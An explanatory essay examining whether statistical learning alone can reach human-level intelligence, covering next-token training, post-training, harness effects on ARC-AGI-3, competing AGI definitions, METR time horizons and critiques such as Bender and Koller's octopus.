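# Can Statistical Learning Alone Reach Human-Level Intelligence, and Do Design and Human Context Matter More Than Compute?

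## The claim and the terms it depends on

Statistical learning is the method behind almost every prominent AI system of the past decade. It fits a model's adjustable numbers to data so that the model's prediction errors shrink. Neural networks, including the large language models that run ChatGPT and Claude, learn this way. Researchers and practitioners disagree about how far the method can go. Some regard it as powerful statistics that cannot become human-level intelligence by itself. They argue that it lacks an understanding of human situations, and that this understanding has to come from interaction with people and from good design. Others answer that general learning methods have repeatedly overtaken hand-made designs once given more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

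Bill Su, the chief executive of a company called Humanlytics, gave a plain popular statement of the first view in *What we get wrong about Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which the technology site IoT For All also published. It is a practitioner's opinion piece. Su writes from his experience of building data and AI products, reports no experiments, and ends up advising product managers on whom to hire. But he sets out the whole chain of reasoning in ordinary language, and its steps are easy to pull apart:

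1. Learning algorithms are necessary for AI but not sufficient. They let machines perceive the world almost as people do, while thinking and acting like a person takes something more.
2. The available data record what people do and hardly ever how they think. In training, a system sees outcomes without the reasoning that led to them, so it cannot comprehend them.
3. A system can sort things into categories, but it cannot create the categories without help from its developers. It may recognise a picture of a baby and have no idea why anyone would want it to.
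4. Much of what looks like ability is hand work. Engineers at Apple and Amazon programmed most of the commands that Siri and Alexa obey.
5. Systems must therefore learn as an apprentice does, by working with people and asking them what they want and why.
6. So the future of AI lies in design, in interaction and in understanding human contexts, "not in more powerful CPUs and algorithms".

Su models the ideal system on a consultant who spends hours questioning a client before proposing anything. People imagine telling Alexa to run their business with no further involvement from them, though they wouldn't expect a consultant to fix it without a conversation.

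The premises about categories and hand-programming describe the voice assistants of 2017, but they no longer hold for AI in general, since nobody programs a language model's abilities command by command. The complaint about data has held up better, though it supports a different conclusion from Su's. If systems fail because no one has recorded how people think, the remedy is to record it, and Su proposes a system that does so by generating its own dataset from conversations with its users. Something must then learn from that dataset, and the essay's only candidate is a learning algorithm. Even if we accept its premises, the argument shows only that the data of 2017 were insufficient, which is a weaker result than showing that statistical learning is insufficient. Su also concludes that processors and algorithms will matter less once systems learn by interaction, but this requires an unstated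 premise that the algorithms of the day could already make use of such conversations.

### Three claims in one

Su treats three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The insufficiency claim is that statistical learning alone cannot reach human-level intelligence. The human-context claim is that the missing ingredient is an understanding of human context, gained by interacting with people. Human context here means the purposes, shared background, relationships and circumstances that determine what a person means or needs. The priority claim is that work on design and human context now yields more progress than work on compute and algorithms.

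A researcher can accept the insufficiency claim and expect a new architecture to be the solution, with no special role for conversation or interface design. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is close to this position, although the systems he wants to build would still learn from data. A researcher can just as consistently think that human context is essential and that a model can learn it from data at sufficient scale, without questioning people. People write down a great many of their quarrels, excuses and reasons, and a model can train on these records.

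The priority claim can stand without the other two. Even if models already matched people in intelligence, they could still lack the context they need. A brilliant tax adviser who never learns that a client has moved abroad will give bad advice, and a well-designed intake form might help the client more than a cleverer adviser would. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher, has argued for an engineering discipline centred on people, and his case does not depend on whether machines can imitate human intelligence. Neither does much of the writing on "human-centred AI". *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) quotes definitions from an academic and from IBM, both based on the aim that AI should enhance or amplify human abilities instead of replacing them. People can adopt that aim whatever they expect learning algorithms to achieve. But the priority claim directly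 conflicts with what Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which exploit growing computation outperform methods that rely on knowledge people build in by hand.

"Design" has several meanings in this debate, which began before machine learning's present success. *Algorithms vs interactions* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2024) recounts that Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, put more weight on human adaptation than AI researchers did. He recalled that in the early 1970s they assumed "the computer ought to adapt to the human", which he considered antithetical to his own view. Su agrees with the designers that effort should go into design, but agrees with Engelbart's opponents that the computer should do the learning. If design means deliberate human choices about a system, people make such choices in at least three places, which are the training,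 the software around the model, and the interface that users see. Su mostly means the interface and the conversations that pass through it. Evidence that one of these places matters is only weak evidence that the others do.

### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four candidates. The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four. For "all", this gives 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.443.

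The next word in the training text is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.443. The model's error, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so here it is −ln 0.443, about 0.81. If the next word had been "that", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.081, the loss would have been 2.51. A probability of 1 for the correct word would give a loss of zero.

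Training then adjusts each word's score in proportion to the gap between its target and its probability. The target is 1 for the right word and 0 for the rest. The table shows one adjustment, with a step of half the gap.

| Candidate | Score before | Probability before | Correction | Score after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.20 | 0.443 | +0.28 | 1.48 | 0.543 |
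| the | 0.90 | 0.328 | −0.16 | 0.74 | 0.258 |
| your | 0.10 | 0.148 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.127 |
| that | −0.50 | 0.081 | −0.04 | −0.54 | 0.072 |

The loss on this word drops from 0.81 to 0.61. In a real network, a long calculation produces the scores, and training changes the parameters, the adjustable numbers used in this calculation. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how each parameter affected the loss, and gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it. Training uses the average loss over a batch of text because the same parameters have to work for every sentence. No one needs to label the text, because the next word is the correct answer.

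Nothing in this procedure mentions flowers or arithmetic. Yet a model that has to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" does better if it has picked up that these are all flowers, and one that has to complete "The square root of 4 is" does better if it has picked up some mathematics. On the strength of such examples, Jurafsky and Martin hold that models acquire knowledge of language, context and the world from next-word prediction, while granting that real-world interaction can help to build more powerful ones. Their flower example is awkward for Su's premise about categories. No developer supplied the category. Human writers did supply it, in a sense, by using the words as they do, so the model has not formed its categories in isolation from people either. (It can also pick up worse things in the same way. A model that keeps meeting "The professor said that he"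 may learn to associate professors with men.)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion to Su's from this simple process. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the other techniques draw out abilities the predictor already has. His evidence is the average loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as in the toy example, the typical probability of the right token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. That looks like a modest gain for so large a change in ability,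 and Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

The figures show loss and ability improving together, but only in one company's models and on one private dataset, while the company was also improving everything else it did to those models. Pachocki concedes a large exception, which is that when a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, its abilities rise drastically but its prediction loss does not fall at all. Still, his account weakens the last step of Su's argument. A machine must converse fluently to question its users as a consultant would, and fluent conversation came with GPT-3.5, which was the product of better algorithms and more computing power.

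### What comes after text prediction

Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model, teaches it to predict the next piece of text. A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents instead of answering requests. According to lecture slides from Berkeley CS 288 (2026), the user therefore has to write the request as if it were part of a web page. To get a Chinese translation, for instance, the user writes a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese translation, but leaves the last translation blank. Jurafsky and Martin's *Post-training* (2025) treats this as a limit on what to expect from a model trained only to predict the next word.

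Developers get past the limit by training the model on human feedback, which consists of people's examples or ratings of a model's answers. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. In preference training, it receives pairs of possible replies, and a person has usually marked the better one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred reply refuses, and the rejected one starts explaining how to fake expense reports. Sharma (2026), in *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture, says that instruction tuning enables a model to follow human intent and that preference training aligns it with implicit human intent.

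This partly meets Su's request, since the model now learns from people's judgements about its own behaviour. But the apprenticeship is limited, because the model does not query raters about their reasons and the ratings record only which reply they preferred. Su's complaint about data applies almost word for word to preference ratings.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that earn a higher score. Developers often use it for preference training, where the score stands in for human taste, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check the result, so no person has to rate it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, lists reinforcement learning on "verifiable tasks" as a separate step and links post-training to better reasoning in models such as OpenAI's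 o1. Slides from the University of Washington (2026) describe post-training as the stage where "we teach models to 'think' before they 'speak'", meaning that they write out their working before answering. Human context plays a small part in training on checkable tasks. People choose the problems and write the checker, and the model can then improve for a long time without further human input.

The last component is the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and the loop in which it works. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, show unusually clearly how much the harness can matter. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for the same model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it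 selects, Astra's best score was 62.7%. In the second, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, its best score was 99.9%. These scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but with both at the maximum the gap is nearly as wide, 62.7% against 98.6%.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later measurement on Astra also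 supports this finding. Differences between harnesses can easily make comparisons between models misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely quoted contrast, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, to two different harnesses. Its publisher, The Next Web, admits there that it had also printed the contrast without this caveat.

### Four meanings of "alone"

Whether statistical learning "alone" can reach human-level intelligence depends on which of these components count as statistical learning. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

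| Reading of "alone" | What the system may use | What people contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text prediction only | Pre-training | The text that they have written |
| With human feedback | Instruction tuning and preference training | Examples and ratings made for the purpose |
| With reinforcement learning | Practice on tasks that give a score | The choice of tasks and of the scoring rule |
| With tools and memory | A harness | Decisions about notes, tools and the working loop |

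No leading system of late 2026 is only a text predictor. OpenAI attributes *GPT-6 Astra* to years of research and major investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Users cannot switch off its reasoning, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Such systems fit the reading with reinforcement learning when considered as trained models, and the reading with tools and memory when considered as products that search, run code and keep records of their work. The trend is also away from the narrowest reading, since improvements in capability focus increasingly on post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account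 of the international scientific report of that name.

The insufficiency claim is easy to defend on its narrowest reading, but that reading applies only to a kind of system that hardly anyone uses. Pachocki would reply that the later stages of training only bring out what pre-training has put into the model. Whether he is right is partly an empirical question. His description is correct if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give good answers that it already gave occasionally. But if it produces solutions that the original predictor would almost never have reached, then the later training has created something, and predicting text was not enough.

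On the widest reading, the insufficiency claim is hard even to state. A harness can contain anything that people know how to program, including an instruction to question the user before starting work, so Su's own remedy would be part of the system he calls insufficient. To defend the claim, a critic has to say that a harness is hand-made software whose contribution does not belong to statistical learning. This distinction can make a large difference, as in the Astra result, where the model is credited with 99.9% if memory counts as an ordinary part of any learner and 62.7% if it counts as the engineers' work. In support of the first view, human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next without anyone's help. The second has some support from ARC Prize, which believes that a future human-level system should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

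When Astra could write and run its own code in a sandbox, ARC Prize described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. None of these set-ups let the model ask a person questions, so the gain from the better harness is evidence that design matters in the engineering sense but does not show whether a machine must learn from people what they mean and need.

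## What counts as human-level intelligence, and where systems stand

Whether statistical learning alone can reach human-level intelligence depends as much on what "human-level intelligence" means as on what "alone" means. People use the phrase, and its near-synonym artificial general intelligence (AGI), in very different ways. In 2026 the trade magazine R&D World presented three views of much the same technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, by which he meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thought AGI had already arrived, but his standard was only an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic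 of language models, thought the belief that AGI was near rested on a confusion.

### Three yardsticks

The most common standard is performance on tasks. A system is at human level if it does nearly all the intellectual tasks people do about as well as people do, regardless of how it achieves this. This standard is easy to apply once someone has chosen the tasks and the people to compare against, but those choices can determine the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, warns that definitions of this type can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

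François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He measures that efficiency over a stated range of tasks and accounts for the system's priors (what it has built in before it starts), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure because a system with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can excel at any number of tasks and still be helpless at the next one. Suppose two students both score 90% in a Portuguese exam, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 1,000. A performance test would rank them equally, but Chollet would rank the first student higher, unless she already spoke Spanish, in which case her priors would explain part of the difference.

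*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the practical worry that a test built on Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

A third yardstick is breadth and autonomy over long periods. An ordinary employee handles many kinds of work, notices when a plan is failing, and is better at the job after a year than on the first day. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, maintain that "AGI" originally meant something similar: flexible competence in many environments, reliable performance under unfamiliar conditions, and behaviour directed at the system's own goals. Learning on the job is part of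 this yardstick because nobody can tell a worker in advance everything the next six months will require.

### A profile of ten abilities

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into a measurement is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include both Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results by working out which abilities tend to vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would be AGI.

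| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
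| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reactions and simple operations | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, and ten came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

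The finer scores make it possible to apply all three yardsticks to one system. GPT-5 earned full marks in every branch of mathematics on the list. It earned nothing for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on one's guesses and is probably the item closest to Chollet's idea. It also earned nothing for retaining what it had learned. GPT-5 is therefore at human level on a performance test, below it on a small test of picking up a new rule, and far below it on learning over time. Its scores on human context were just as uneven, with full marks for theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and none for remembering a user's preferences and applying them unprompted later.

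A total of 57 conceals most of this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a high score for speed make up for having no memory. One remedy is to combine the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a single very low score pulls the whole result down. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this to the same data. On memory retrieval, GPT-5 scored 67% for fluency and 0% for avoiding made-up facts. The ordinary average of the two is 33.5%, but the geometric version is about 0.1%. Applied strictly to the ten main scores, the rule would give GPT-5 zero overall. That seems too harsh, since the model knows calculus, but it shows how much any single "AGI score" depends on the choice of formula. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component,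 and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. The profile is therefore more useful now as a checklist than as a measure of current systems.

### Results up to late 2026

Measured by performance, AI systems have improved fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems between them and the set had shrunk from 50 problems to 43. But faulty problems could explain only part of such a large rise.

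The answers to those problems were already known. For a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses conjectures that nobody had settled. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. From 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that looked hardest and most interesting. The AI has to prove or disprove each in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allows one attempt per conjecture, $300 and 72 hours of working time, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet. Astra scored 3%, which is about two conjectures.

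By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. OpenAI did not produce those proofs under Epoch's limits, so they don't contradict Astra's 3%, but they show how quickly a low score under a fixed budget can stop reflecting what AI can do.

Astra's two results look very different when compared with human performance. By Bloom's standard, a human who solved any one of these problems would have a paper worthy of a high-level journal. A well-educated adult would score zero, so even 3% is far above the human level Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. A group of specialists might score higher with enough time, but nobody has given them the same test under the same limits.

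A Lean proof also leaves some work for people. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Lean's checker removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. For the Erdős set, Bloom did part of this work beforehand by choosing important problems and reviewing the statements that Epoch's software had translated into Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) offers other evidence that AI can do important mathematics. It credits AI systems with significant autonomous contributions by July 2026, including one on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart.

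Ordinary exams have become less informative because language models now exceed 90% on popular tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam as a harder replacement, with questions at the frontier of human knowledge. A high score on it would be good evidence of expert academic knowledge, but weaker evidence of anything broader. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains, a model may have been trained on the questions, pieced together answers from similar ones, or found a shortcut that works only on that test. The Erdős set avoids the most serious of these problems, because no proof existed for a model to memorise.

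Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but they do not measure its efficiency in Chollet's sense. Although the games control for familiarity with the task, the scores are not adjusted for the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand. A defender of the models could answer that evolution also gave people a good deal before they played their first game. Chollet anticipates this objection by asking that machines and people start from similar built-in knowledge. That is a fair condition for a contest, but a language model can hardly meet it.

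### Long tasks and open-ended work

The best-known measurement of sustained work comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form the curve is

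p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b were 1, the system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can be left alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also averages over quite different outcomes. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

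Horizons have grown quickly, and in January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks, which alone raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, and lowered its estimates for versions of GPT-4. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single value. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts at 16 hours or more. METR warned the same day that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. This limit of the test does not show whether the systems themselves have reached a limit.

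A system with a 16-hour horizon may be unable to do two days of an established employee's work. The experts who provide METR's timings have little background on the task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. It also involves other people, and often nobody can score the result automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR removed most of the human context from its tasks to make the comparison fair, but Su and others believe that this context is what machines lack. Long horizons are therefore strong evidence that models can sustain technical work, but hardly any evidence against the human-context claim.

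Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a real job. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

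Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents used models that came before Astra. Authors may also undervalue an approach that differs from their own, although they are better placed than most reviewers to notice a shallow answer. Still, the contrast with mathematics is suggestive. An Erdős conjecture has an exact statement, and the agent can use a checker at any moment to find out whether it has finished. In machine learning research, the agent has to decide which experiment would count as an answer, and the agents struggled even though they could build and run the experiments.

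### The argument that it is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start by assuming that humans have general intelligence. A few researchers deny this, but Chen and colleagues set that view aside as too far from the usual debate.

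Chen and colleagues next describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the comment, they require breadth across fields and real depth within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field, humanlike thinking or superhuman ability, because no individual person meets such standards. This part of the argument is persuasive against critics who treat one silly mistake as proof that a model has no intelligence. But the definition is inconsistent. In a discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could fix this by excluding movement from cognitive tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues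 do explicitly. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects to a related slip from "general intelligence" in the ordinary sense to "AGI" as a technical term.

The argument's third premise is that we should infer understanding in machines as we do in other people, from what they say and do. We never look inside other people's heads to check, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. Most of the published replies attack this premise. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, raises an old counterexample, a gigantic look-up table that stores a good answer to every possible question. It would converse perfectly but have no intelligence. He adds that when a person answers well, we already know that a human brain produced the answer, and that this knowledge rightly affects what we infer. The example shows that the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but it has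 become less convincing as an account of actual models, since nobody could have stored a proof of a conjecture that no one had proved.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the comparison between people and models is also lopsided because we know what produces a language model's output, statistical training to predict tokens, but not what produces human thought. He writes that this known mechanism is enough to explain the output, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, we would need behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain. But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's test also seems impossible for any machine to pass, because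 a machine's mechanism will always account for what it does. By the same reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent once we had a complete theory of the brain.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose shorter reply also appeared in *Nature*, offer a more useful version of the objection. They describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back while the models still answered confidently. This difference in process matters because it leads to different behaviour when conditions change. We can therefore still judge systems by their behaviour if we test them more widely.

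Chen and colleagues then claim that models meet the standard. They distinguish three levels of evidence. The first is passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. They place current models at this second level and do not require the third, revolutionary discovery, because few humans achieve it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that developers can train for such tests, and that solving Erdős problems shows little, since some stayed open because they were obscure and the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. Newer evidence weakens part of that reply. Bloom chose his 68 problems for their apparent difficulty, and Quanta Magazine described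 an AI solution from 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Their other complaints, that models lack persistent goals and rely on people to set and correct their work, have held up better, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues supports them to some extent.

The last premise is that the remaining objections demand things that intelligence doesn't need. Present models start work only when someone asks, but the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when questioned. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Both replies assume that intelligence should be judged by performance. Chollet would answer that the master who learned faster is more intelligent, even though both play equally well, and would probably adapt better if the rules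 changed. Will Conner, another contributor at Daily Nous, makes a similar point about autonomy, arguing that if general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, an oracle doesn't have it. Chen and colleagues show that human-level intelligence has arrived by one respectable standard, but not that the other standards are wrong.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would reject all these measures. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), they argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a machine with an individual is a category error. They are right that scientists depend on institutions and a shared language. But if intelligence belongs only to groups, an individual person does not have it either, and an AI that works with people is presumably part of the group. Their argument is better support for the claim that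 human context matters, since it explains why ability in isolation might be of limited use.

### The mathematician who forgets

Reynolds doubts that we could call a system generally intelligent if it proved an open conjecture one day and remembered nothing of that work the next. He observed in 2025 that many models were already in roughly this position and relied on long inputs or searches of stored text to make up for it.

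By performance, the system passes as long as each task fits into a day, since forgetting a proof doesn't make it invalid. It fails if the tasks include "carry on with the project we started last month". Chollet's yardstick is harder to apply. The system may learn very fast within the day, but his definition also covers memory, and a learner that has to repeat the same lesson every morning needs far more experience to gain the same skill. By the third yardstick it plainly fails, since it will be no better at its job after a year than at the start. Hendrycks and colleagues could give it as many as 90 points out of 100, and they use almost exactly this case to warn against trusting the total.

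Cases of severe amnesia make the negative verdict harder to defend. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and does not think that such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent. That seems right, yet nobody would expect such a patient to run a long project without help. A system may therefore count as intelligent and still be unable to replace a human worker, and people who argue about "human-level" AI often confuse the two questions. Whether the system can replace a worker matters more for Su's purposes, because questioning a client is pointless if the system loses the answers overnight.

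A system could keep notes, as people do, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard searchable records and very long inputs as workarounds that hide the missing ability. They argue that search retrieves facts without giving the system an integrated memory of its experience, and that long inputs become expensive and stop working over days or weeks. Still, it would be unfair to disqualify notes on principle. A better test would give the system and a new employee the same job for several months, let both write down whatever they liked, and measure how much each improved. FrontierMath and METR's tasks cannot measure this improvement because each task starts from scratch.

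Failing that test would not prove that statistical learning is insufficient, either. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience. That would also be statistical learning, continued after the product's release.

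## Arguments that statistics cannot be enough

Critics have several reasons for thinking that statistical learning cannot reach human-level intelligence, and a good answer to one may not answer another. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compiled a list of the published arguments. Some critics argue, for example, that a learner would need more innate knowledge than engineers know how to supply, or more data than anyone can collect. Others argue that current methods cannot produce a particular ability, such as building causal models of the world or using common sense.

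AI Impacts left out arguments that a machine might lack real understanding even if it performed as well as a person, because such a machine would transform the world anyway. These arguments are easy to confuse with arguments that a machine cannot perform that well, as happens in the best-known objection to language models.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, asked readers to imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never been on land taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes smoothly, but one day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon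 out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on text gets only the words, and in their view no amount of text contains the link. They conclude that such a system cannot learn meaning, and so expect it to fail when asked a demanding enough question, a prediction about performance that experiments can test.

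Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches the argument to undergraduates at the University of Toronto, thinks the octopus has better prospects than Bender and Koller suggest. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) compares it to an astronomer. Early astronomers saw lights moving across the sky without knowing what moved them. They invented many wrong theories, some of which used epicycles (small circles added to a planet's main orbit) to fix their predictions. But they also preferred simpler theories when the evidence was otherwise equal, and they eventually made progress. The octopus could do the same by looking for the simplest account of life on land that would explain all the messages.

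The octopus might start from things it shares with the islanders. If certain words become common when the tide is high, it can guess that they are about tides, and then use them to decode conversations about physics. Guerzhoy asks his students whether constants such as π could serve as a similar starting point even if the octopus shared no experience with the islanders. He concedes one important difference, that the octopus cannot choose what to observe, at least until it starts sending messages. This could slow it down a great deal. But Kepler also worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected.

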